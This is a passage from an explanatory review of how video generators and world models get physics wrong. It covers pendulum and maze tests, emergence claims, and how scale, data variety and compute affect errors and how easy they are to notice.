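| Softening | Takes longer per swing when it swings wider | 0.74% | 5 of 6 |

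Softening occurs because $\sin\theta$ is smaller than $\theta$, so gravity pulls a widely swinging lamp back less strongly than a simple linear formula predicts. If $T_n$ is the period of a very small swing, the period of a swing that starts at angle $\theta_0$ (in radians) is

$$T = T_n\left(1 + \frac{\theta_0^2}{16} + \cdots\right)$$

A lamp released at 60° takes 7.1% longer per swing than one released at 10°.

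The 0.74% is a ratio of squared distances. In ordinary distance, softening shifts the lamp by about 9% of its typical swing, since $\sqrt{0.0074} \approx 0.086$. Most of this effect comes from the 1% of training clips in which the lamp swings beyond 45°. The signal was therefore small overall but much easier to detect in those few clips.

To measure softening, Li and colleagues stopped the shaking and had each model continue from two seconds of a correct swing. They divided the period after a wide release by the period after a 10° release, then calculated how much of the true lengthening the model reproduced:

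$$\eta = \frac{R_{\text{model}} - 1}{R_{\text{true}} - 1}$$

Here $R$ is the ratio of the two periods. A score of 1 means the model reproduces the softening exactly, and 0 means it shows none. Five models had median scores between 0.60 and 1.32, and they passed because they were closer to the real pendulum than to one without softening. A model can therefore pass with only 60% of the true effect.

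The models might have copied the rhythm of the two-second clip. To check, Li and colleagues replaced the clip with one of a swing that had no softening but ended in the same position. The scores fell by only 0.02 to 0.20, so copying can't explain most of the result. Wan also responded correctly in 60 of 63 tests in which the researchers changed or stopped the shaking halfway through, which is evidence that it wasn't replaying training videos.

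### The law, the starting state and the rollout

When the models received a single frame instead of two seconds of video, only Wan reproduced the softening, with three of four random seeds. HunyuanVideo's lamp stayed frozen every time it started at 60°, but when given two seconds of video of the lamp swinging, the model continued the motion with the correct lengthening.

Li and colleagues use this difference to distinguish learning a law from inferring the starting state. A pendulum's future depends on its position and speed, but a single picture shows only the position, so the model has to infer that a lamp at 60° is at rest and about to fall. In training, every lamp started from its normal hanging position, so this picture was unfamiliar. When the lamp started at 10° or 20°, all six models made it swing nearly every time.

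The frozen lamp is a hallucination, but the model may still have learned how pendulums move. Similarly, a generator given only one frame in the Physics-IQ test may score lower because a single frame doesn't show how fast the objects are moving.

A model also has to carry the state forward. Each video in the study is 12 seconds long, and the models generate it two seconds at a time, using the last two seconds of their own output as input. When Li and colleagues replaced this input with correct frames, the error in the lamp's horizontal position after the first two seconds fell by 61% to 76%. Most of the error therefore came from the state carried over from the previous part of the video. When they froze the correct input at its last frame, which removed the motion but kept the picture, errors were about ten times larger.

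Ordinary quality scores didn't reveal these differences. HunyuanVideo had the second-lowest position error and a better appearance score than Wan, even though the lamp in its videos could hang motionless at 60°.

The softening is emergent only in a limited sense. The training penalty didn't include the law, but the training videos followed it exactly. Before this training, none of the six models produced a normal swing in any of 60 tests, so the ability didn't come from their pretraining alone. Li and colleagues also trained two models without a pretrained generator. Both learned the softening from the same videos, and their error on ordinary test cases was about half of Wan's.

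Pretraining helped mainly with unfamiliar scenes. The two models without pretraining couldn't keep the lamp's shape when given a single starting frame with the lamp at 45° or 60°, and they merged three hanging objects into one. All six pretrained models kept the three objects separate. Wan also made a lamp in a real photograph swing at close to the correct rhythm, although its training for this task used only computer-generated lamps.

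The evidence is strong for hanging objects, but their motion is continuous and follows a simple equation. In a further test, Wan learned to simulate a block that rocks and hits the floor. Its rollouts showed at most 31% of the sudden loss of rotational speed that a real impact causes.

### From "not trained for" to "emergent"

The argument for emergence in Veo 3 is that the model solves mazes although its developers trained it only to generate video, so the ability emerged from that training. Whether this argument holds depends on what the training videos contained and on whether the video model itself finds the solution. If "emergent" also means sudden, it also depends on how testers measure success.

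**The training data may contain the task.** The web has videos of people solving mazes and Sudokus, and tutorials on separating an object from its background. A generator trained on many of these has had examples to learn from, even if nobody chose them for that purpose. Wiedemer and colleagues found possible evidence of this in Veo 3, which separated objects better when the prompt asked for a green background than for a white one (0.74 against 0.66). They suggest that the common use of green screens may be the reason.

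He et al. measured how much such examples can help. They compared three open generators with versions that other researchers had further trained on a million synthetic examples of visual reasoning. The figures are average scores on VGI-Bench tasks, grouped by how closely each task's structure matched the training examples.

| Generator | Close match | Partial match | No match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.2 | 15.3 → 55.8 | 17.8 → 34.9 | 29.2 → 35.4 |
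| Wan 2.1 | 11.3 → 25.1 | 17.0 → 20.2 | 25.6 → 22.0 |
| LTX-2.3 | 15.0 → 24.1 | 18.2 → 23.6 | 15.5 → 19.2 |

The gains were largest on tasks that matched those in training, but two of the three generators also improved on tasks that didn't, so some of what they learned transferred. A high score on a familiar type of task is still weak evidence of a general ability. To rule out familiarity, developers could search their training data for the task, or remove such examples and train again. Outsiders can test the model on an invented puzzle with new rules that no existing video could show.

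**A language model may solve the task.** Google's system uses a language model to rewrite each prompt before the video generator receives it. This model could work out the answer and include it in the new prompt. Wiedemer and colleagues say this probably explains the Sudoku result. To check other tasks, they gave the pictures to the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro, which couldn't reliably solve the mazes, symmetry puzzles or robot navigation task by itself.

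This makes it unlikely that a language model solved those three tasks alone, but it could still have provided part of the solution, and the check doesn't cover the other tasks. The same doubt applies to a Sudoku video in which Sora 2 put a question mark in an empty cell before filling it in. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign of real problem-solving, but a tutorial in the training data or a rewritten prompt could also explain it. Running the same prompts without the rewriter, or publishing the rewritten prompts, would help settle the question.

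**A strict score can turn steady progress into a jump.** Suppose a maze takes nine moves and the video counts as correct only if every move is legal. If the moves are independent, a model that gets 90% of them right solves 39% of the mazes, and one that gets 98% right solves 83%. Allowing ten tries makes the change happen earlier and more suddenly:

| Correct moves | Mazes solved in one try | Mazes solved at least once in ten tries |
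|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.2% | 2% |
| 60% | 1% | 10% |
| 70% | 4% | 34% |
| 80% | 13% | 76% |
| 90% | 39% | 99% |
| 98% | 83% | Almost 100% |

Under these assumptions, the rise from Veo 2's 14% to Veo 3's 78% could come from an increase in the share of correct moves from about 63% to 80%. That would still be a large improvement, but it wouldn't require a new ability. Google also hasn't published enough about how the versions differ to attribute the gain to size.

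A sudden jump in the share of solved mazes can still matter in practice, because a maze with one illegal move remains unsolved. To find out whether the underlying skill also changes suddenly, testers would need to report both the share of correct moves and the share of solved mazes for several models that differ only in size.

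## Whether these problems grow or shrink with scale

Several research groups have trained series of models that differ in size but share a design and training data, which lets us check whether larger models hallucinate less. The answer depends on what developers scale up and which errors testers count.

### Four kinds of scale and three outcomes

A developer can give a model more parameters, more training data, more varied training data, or more computation each time it generates a video. These often change together, but they aren't interchangeable. For example, another thousand hours of motorway driving adds data but very little variety. Most scaling studies plot training compute, which grows with both the number of parameters and the number of examples processed.

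There are also three outcomes to separate: the error rate (the share of videos that are false), severity (how far a false video departs from the truth), and how hard the error is to notice. If errors become harder to notice, more videos can mislead viewers even as the error rate falls. For example, if 10% of a small model's videos are false and viewers miss 20% of those errors, 2% of its videos mislead someone. If only 5% of a larger model's videos are false but viewers miss 60% of the errors, 3% of its videos mislead someone.

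Extra computation at generation time has had mixed results. Picking the most probable of eight clips raised the Physics-IQ score in Zheng and colleagues' tests, but scoring more candidate actions didn't help Kim and colleagues' planner where training data were very sparse. The studies below mostly concern the other three kinds of scaling.

### Speeds outside the training range

Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, trained video generators on simulated scenes with exact physics: a ball moving at constant speed, two balls colliding, and a ball falling in a curve. The models had 22.5 million to 456 million parameters and took no actions as input. Each received three frames, enough to work out the ball's speed, and generated the rest of a 32-frame video. A program measured the average difference between the generated and true velocities.

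In training, the balls moved at speeds from 1 to 4. One test used new cases from the same ranges of speed and size. The other used balls that were slower or faster, smaller or larger, than any in training.

For constant motion within the training range, the error fell from 0.022 for the smallest model, trained on 30,000 videos, to 0.012 for a 310-million-parameter model trained on 3 million. The program that measures the error is off by 0.010 on the simulator's own footage, so there was almost nothing left to improve. Outside the training range, the larger model's error was 0.427, about 35 times its error within the range.

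Scaling up didn't reliably reduce this second error. For a model with 89.5 million parameters, it was 0.433 with 30,000 videos, 0.328 with 300,000 and 0.358 with 3 million. The last figure is lower than the larger model's 0.427. A 456-million-parameter model brought no improvement either. But all the added videos came from the same range of speeds, so this experiment didn't test whether a wider range would reduce the error.

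When the training videos showed balls moving only at speeds of 1 to 1.25 or 3.75 to 4, the models tended to make a medium-speed ball speed up or slow down towards one of those ranges. When the gap was narrower, they mostly got the speeds in between right. In collisions, too, errors stayed small for missing speeds that fell between training speeds, but grew large for speeds outside the training range. Adding a few videos at extreme speeds may therefore help more than adding millions from the middle of the range.

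### New combinations of familiar objects

Kang and colleagues found that scaling helped much more when the objects were familiar and only the combination was new. They used a simulator in which objects such as balls, bars and jars fall and hit each other. Each scene contains a red ball and four of eight object types, which gives 70 possible combinations, or *templates*. They held back ten templates for testing, and ten people judged whether the generated videos obeyed the laws of physics.

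| Parameters | Training templates | Training videos | Abnormal, familiar templates | Abnormal, new templates | PSNR, new templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 456 million | 6 | 0.6 million | 3% | 67% | 25.5 dB |
| 456 million | 30 | 3 million | 3% | 18% | 27.1 dB |
| 456 million | 60 | 6 million | 2% | 10% | 27.3 dB |
| 89.5 million | 60 | 6 million | 3% | 24% | 27.0 dB |

The number of templates and the number of videos rose together, so either could explain the fall from 67% to 10%. The variety of templates is the more likely cause, because every template had 100,000 videos and the model trained on six templates already did well on those six. All the models also processed the same number of videos in training, since those with smaller datasets repeated them more often. Training on 6 million videos of the same six templates would show whether quantity alone has the same effect.

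With identical data, the larger model also produced abnormal videos less than half as often as the smaller one. Hansen and Wang couldn't test the effect of size, because all their models had 350 million parameters. A model that fails in 24% of new scenes and one that fails in 10% differ by only 0.3 dB in PSNR.

The judges didn't see the correct video and were told to go by first impressions, so the percentages reflect only errors that people notice. A model would also have improved on this test if its errors had only become harder to notice.

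### Copying the nearest example

The failures outside the training range show what Kang and colleagues call "case-based" generalization, in which the model imitates the closest training example instead of applying a rule. In one experiment, they trained a model on fast balls moving in both directions, then showed it a slow ball moving right. Sometimes the ball turned round after the opening frames. With a model trained only on balls moving right, slow balls never turned round, but they did speed up.

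They also tested which features determine how close a new case is to the training examples. When a model trained on red balls and blue squares was given a video that began with a red square, the square turned into a red ball. Blue balls likewise turned into blue squares, and this pattern held in all 1,400 test cases. Comparing the features in pairs showed that colour was the most likely to be preserved, followed by size, velocity and shape.

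Their explanation is that changing an object's colour alters nearly all its pixels, while turning a square into a ball alters only the corners. To test this, they replaced the square with a ring, which differs from a ball in many more pixels than a square does. The ranking then broke down, and a red ring could become either a red ball or a blue ring. So the ranking probably reflects pixel differences in these particular scenes, and it may not hold for footage of real objects.

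### Small models, toy scenes and no pretraining

The largest of these models has less than a tenth of the parameters of some generators that anyone can download, so a trend that is flat up to 456 million parameters could still change at 10 billion. But the results do show that an excellent score within the training range is no evidence of a good score outside it.

A coloured ball on a plain background gives a model few clues about physics beyond the ball itself, whereas ordinary video shows objects moving at a huge range of speeds. But a simple scene should also make the rule easier to find. Motion at constant velocity follows about the simplest law there is, and the models had up to 3 million examples of it.

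Kang and colleagues tested the objection that their models lacked pretraining. They took Stable Video Diffusion, a generator pretrained on internet video, and trained it further on footage of constant motion. Its error was 0.051 inside the training range and 0.908 outside, compared with 0.014 and 0.358 for the 89.5-million-parameter model trained from scratch. Pretraining didn't help here, but the test covered only one older generator, on footage very unlike its earlier training data. Five of the six pretrained generators in the lamp study reproduced a subtle pendulum law, but their further training included clips of wide swings that showed it.

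A developer who can't make a model extrapolate could instead try to widen the training data to cover every relevant case. A web-scale dataset covers ordinary motion, but it covers a robot's missed grasps much less well because people rarely film them.

### A cube with three hidden faces

Video models also have to keep track of things the camera can't see. *Scaling Video Generation for Reasoning* (Guo, Wu et al., 2026) tests this with a 2×2×2 Rubik's Cube that starts out solved. The camera shows 12 of its 24 stickers. A prompt lists nine turns, and the model has to generate a video of all of them. Stickers move out of view and return later, so the model must account for every turn to colour them correctly.

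They trained models of seven sizes, from 20 million to about 1 billion parameters, on up to 8 million videos. The table gives results after 5 million videos for models that generate the video one latent frame at a time. A frame counts as correct only if all 12 visible stickers are right.

| Parameters | Correct frames, average over nine turns | Correct after the ninth turn | Correct after the ninth turn, given the true history |
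|---|---|---|---|
| 20 million | 33.9% | 0% | 5% |
| 30 million | 42.2% | 0% | 9% |
| 70 million | 52.6% | 0% | 22% |
| 120 million | 48.1% | 1% | 9% |
| 270 million | 63.6% | 3% | 38% |
| 550 million | 64.6% | 5% | 45% |
| 1 billion | 71.0% | 10% | 45% |

Larger models were more accurate overall at this stage, but even the largest, which got 71% of all frames right, got the last frame right only 10% of the time. At most 10% of its videos were therefore right throughout. When the model was given the true frames up to the final turn, it got the last frame right 45% of the time. Much of the failure at the end therefore came from errors in the model's own earlier output, though more than half of the last frames were wrong even without those errors.

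A larger model can also do worse if it has had too little training. With about 0.1 petaflop-days of compute (a petaflop-day is $8.64 \times 10^{19}$ calculations), the 70-million-parameter model got 44.6% of frames right and the largest model got 0.3%, though the largest reached 83.7% after 3.14 petaflop-days. For a model of fixed size, more data soon added little. Going from 5 to 8 million videos raised the 120-million-parameter model from 48.1% to 49.3%.

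### What the last few percent would cost

To estimate the compute needed for reliable videos, Guo and colleagues took the best accuracy $a$ at each level of compute $C$ and fitted a power law to the error:

$$1 - a = A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

The exponent $\alpha$ sets how quickly the error falls. The curve was fitted twice, once to the middle third of the points and once to the final third.

| Accuracy measure | Points used | $\alpha$ | Petaflop-days for 98% |
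|---|---|---|---|
| Average over frames | Middle third | 0.218 | 423,000 |
| Average over frames | Final third | 1.055 | 24 |
| All nine frames correct | Middle third | 0.119 | 140 trillion |
| All nine frames correct | Final third | 0.793 | 249 |

Halving the error takes about 24 times as much compute with the first exponent and about twice as much with the second. At the efficiency the paper assumes, 24 petaflop-days is roughly 1,100 hours on one H100 processor, while 423,000 petaflop-days is over 20 million hours. Guo and colleagues rightly call the projections illustrative. The fits to complete videos rest on only six points each. Still, in every version, getting a whole video right takes far more compute than getting the average frame right.

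The later fit estimates that about 36% of videos are fully correct at 3.14 petaflop-days, when average frame accuracy is over 80%. Models that generated all frames jointly never produced a fully correct video in the tests.

Accuracy improved with extra labels as well as with scale. Guo and colleagues trained a 20-million-parameter model to predict the sticker colours along with the video, and fed those predictions back into the generator. Frame accuracy rose from 31.1% to 67.3% on the same 3 million videos. A video-only model with 550 million parameters needed about 30 times as much training compute to reach the same accuracy. The method needs labels that are available for a simulated cube but not for a street scene.

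### Why validation loss doesn't rank the models

Developers usually track *validation loss*, the average prediction error on held-out videos, because it is easy to compute and falls smoothly. In the cube study, it followed an approximate power law. Within one model, lower loss generally went with more correct stickers, but loss could be a very poor guide for comparing models. After 1.5 million videos, the largest model had a lower loss than the 70-million-parameter one but got only 3.7% of frames right, while the smaller model got 41%.

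The two measurements differ in two ways. Loss, like PSNR, is an average over the whole scene, so a model can lower it without getting one more sticker right. The loss test also gives the model the true earlier frames, whereas a model generating a video has to build on its own earlier frames. Guo and colleagues didn't measure how much each difference contributes. Either way, we can't conclude from a smooth loss curve that hallucination is falling at the same rate.

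Most scaling laws for world models describe loss. Pearce and colleagues fitted such laws in 2024, mainly for games, and others later did so for driving models that predict video token by token. Two studies from 2026 extend the approach to much larger models.

### Robots up to 8 billion parameters

*RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez et al., 2026) trained action-conditioned world models with 22 million to 8 billion parameters on recordings from 12 kinds of robot. The models deterministically predict the latents of a frozen encoder, so they aren't video generators. A separate decoder turns their predictions into pictures for people to inspect.

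They measured the average error over nine predicted steps and fitted

$$L(C) = E + A\,C^{\alpha - \gamma \ln C}$$

where $C$ is training compute and $E$ is a floor that more compute can't lower. The extra term $\gamma \ln C$ lets the rate of improvement change along the curve. A fit to models of up to 2 billion parameters predicted the errors of the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models to within 0.0006 on real robot recordings, where the errors themselves are above 0.2. An ordinary power law missed by 0.0020.

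The fit gives a floor of about 0.22 for real robots and 0.17 for a simulated kitchen, and Zholus and colleagues conclude that the models are close to the limit of what they can learn from this training data. They expect further progress to require more recordings, and more diverse ones. The floor is less certain than the curve. The ordinary power law gives a floor of 0.075 for the kitchen, less than half the other estimate. The floor also depends on more than the data, because training on longer rollouts lowered it.

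Models with lower prediction error also planned better. In the simulated kitchen, models could move the arm to a target after about $10^{20}$ training calculations, but none could push an object towards a target until about $10^{22}$. The push test is scored as success or failure, so the scoring rule may explain part of this sudden start. On a real robot, the 8-billion-parameter model lifted an object in 50% of attempts and the 4-billion-parameter model in 30%. Larger models didn't always plan better, though. With short training rollouts, a 300-million-parameter model got past an obstacle better than a 1-billion-parameter model.

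Zholus and colleagues call their test data out-of-distribution because the scenes are new, but both test sets come from collections that are also in the training mix, with the same robots and similar tasks. Testing in a new kitchen is useful, but it corresponds to Kang and colleagues' new cases within the training range. It doesn't show what happens when the arm moves faster than in any of the recordings.

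### Driving video up to 9 billion parameters

In *How Far Can 5.500 Hours of Driving Take You?*, Besnier, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained video generators on dashcam footage from 28 countries. They fitted scaling laws to models with 1.6 million to 1.1 billion parameters, then used those laws to predict the validation loss of a 9-billion-parameter model. The predicted loss of 0.0753 was 3.6% below the actual loss of 0.0781.

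The prediction was less accurate than it sounds, because the 1.1-billion-parameter model had already reached 0.0828. The law predicted a further drop of 0.0075, but the actual drop was 0.0047, a little under two thirds of that. Besnier and colleagues think this happened because they had to lower the learning rate to keep the largest model's training stable.

Another experiment tested how much distinct footage a model needs. A 135-million-parameter model processed the same number of clips each time, drawn from smaller and smaller parts of the collection. Cutting the footage from 5,500 hours to 55 raised the loss only from 0.0939 to 0.0980, but the loss rose sharply at 5.5 hours.

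Fifty-five hours of video may be too little for a model to learn rare events such as crashes. The full collection consists of about 307,000 one-minute videos. If one in 1,000 showed a crash, the full collection would contain about 307 crashes, and a random hundredth of it would contain about three. A model trained on the smaller set could handle crashes very badly with hardly any change in its average loss.

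Besnier and colleagues didn't measure out-of-distribution error. They split the footage by trip and kept the same mix of countries in training and test data. They also evaluated the models on another driving dataset, nuScenes, but only after training them further on it. So the two largest scaling studies neither contradict Kang and colleagues' result nor confirm it at billions of parameters.

### Comparing sizes on physics tests and social skew

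Scores on public physics benchmarks are hard to use for judging the effect of scale because most of the tested generators come from different developers. NVIDIA's Cosmos 3 family comes in versions with 4, 16 and 64 billion parameters. *Physis-Lang* (Lu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports that the unmodified 16-billion-parameter version scored 40.23 on Physics-IQ Verified, a version of the Physics-IQ test, which compares clips with real experiments. The 5-billion-parameter Wan 2.2 scored 25.88. The two models also differ in training data and design, so the gap can't be attributed to parameter count. Rankings also depend on the test. Google's Veo 3.1 scored below the Cosmos model on Physics-IQ Verified (34.99) but above it on another physics benchmark, PhyGround (69.24 against 65.18).

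Physis-Lang improves a generator without enlarging it. It trains the model on 183,000 real videos, many of them chosen to cover physics that generators get wrong, with captions that spell out causes and effects. It also adds a physical description to each prompt. These changes raised the 16-billion-parameter model to 43.41 and 69.90 on the two tests. If a company made such changes while releasing a larger model, outsiders could easily mistake the gain for an effect of size.

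Comparing model sizes within one family can also mislead if the smaller model scores well by generating simpler actions, as Wang and colleagues suspect the smallest Wan model does.

Audits of Sora, Kling, Luma and other products can't isolate the effect of scale on social skew either, because the products also differ in captions and tuning, and both can change who appears. There is also no general reason to expect skew to fall as models grow. If 75% of the doctors in the training videos are men, a model that learned the data perfectly would show 75% men. As models grew closer to that figure, one that had shown 90% men would become less skewed, while one that had shown 70% would become more skewed. Training models of several sizes on the same captioned videos, with the same text encoder, would show which happens.

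### Are the remaining errors more convincing?

A common worry is that larger models make fewer errors, but ones that are harder to spot. The cube study supports part of this. A 270-million-parameter model drew a convincing cube after 0.034 petaflop-days of training, but in the example Guo and colleagues show, some visible stickers were still the wrong colour until it had used 17 times as much compute. Another model in the study made the requested ninth turn in about 81% of videos, but the stickers were right afterwards in only 0.3%. A viewer who checked only the movement would have missed the sticker errors in most of the videos.

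In driving models, scale also improved image quality much more than route-following. Besnier and colleagues fine-tuned two models, with 1.1 and 9 billion parameters, to follow a given route. The larger model scored 34% lower on one measure of the distance between real and generated images, but its average deviation from the real car's path was only slightly smaller, at 3.84 metres compared with 3.92. However, the larger model's lower learning rate may have weakened its response to the route, so size isn't the only possible explanation for the small gain.

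However, some errors in larger models are still easy to see. In videos from Kang and colleagues' 456-million-parameter model, a ball vanished, and a rigid bar broke on contact and then became whole again. These examples are evidence against the idea that only subtle errors remain in larger models, at least at that size.

"More convincing" can also mean either that a larger share of errors are subtle or that there are more subtle errors. Suppose a small model makes 1,000 videos, of which 80 are obviously false and 20 are subtly false. A larger model also makes 1,000, of which 10 are obviously false and 20 are subtly false. The subtle share of false videos has risen from 20% to 67%, but viewers are no more likely to be fooled, because the number of subtle errors is the same. It would be worrying if obvious errors turned into subtle ones, because the number of subtle errors would then rise.

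None of these scaling experiments measured how often people miss an error of a given severity as models grow. To measure this, a tester could train models of several sizes on the same simulated scenes and give each the same starting frames and actions. The tester would then compare each video with the simulator's output to find the false ones and measure how severe their errors are, for example by how far a ball ends up from its true position. People would judge a mixture of correct and false videos without knowing which model made them. The correct videos are needed because a viewer who rejected every video would otherwise get a perfect score.

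Detecting a rise in missed errors from 40% to 60% would take roughly 95 false videos per model, with errors of matched severity and one judgement per video. If only 5% of a large model's videos are false, that means generating about 1,900 videos. If viewers miss more errors of equal severity as parameters increase, the larger models' errors are more convincing. If the miss rate stays flat, their errors seem more convincing only because the obvious ones disappeared first. Repeating the test with more varied data at a fixed model size would show whether variety has the same effect.
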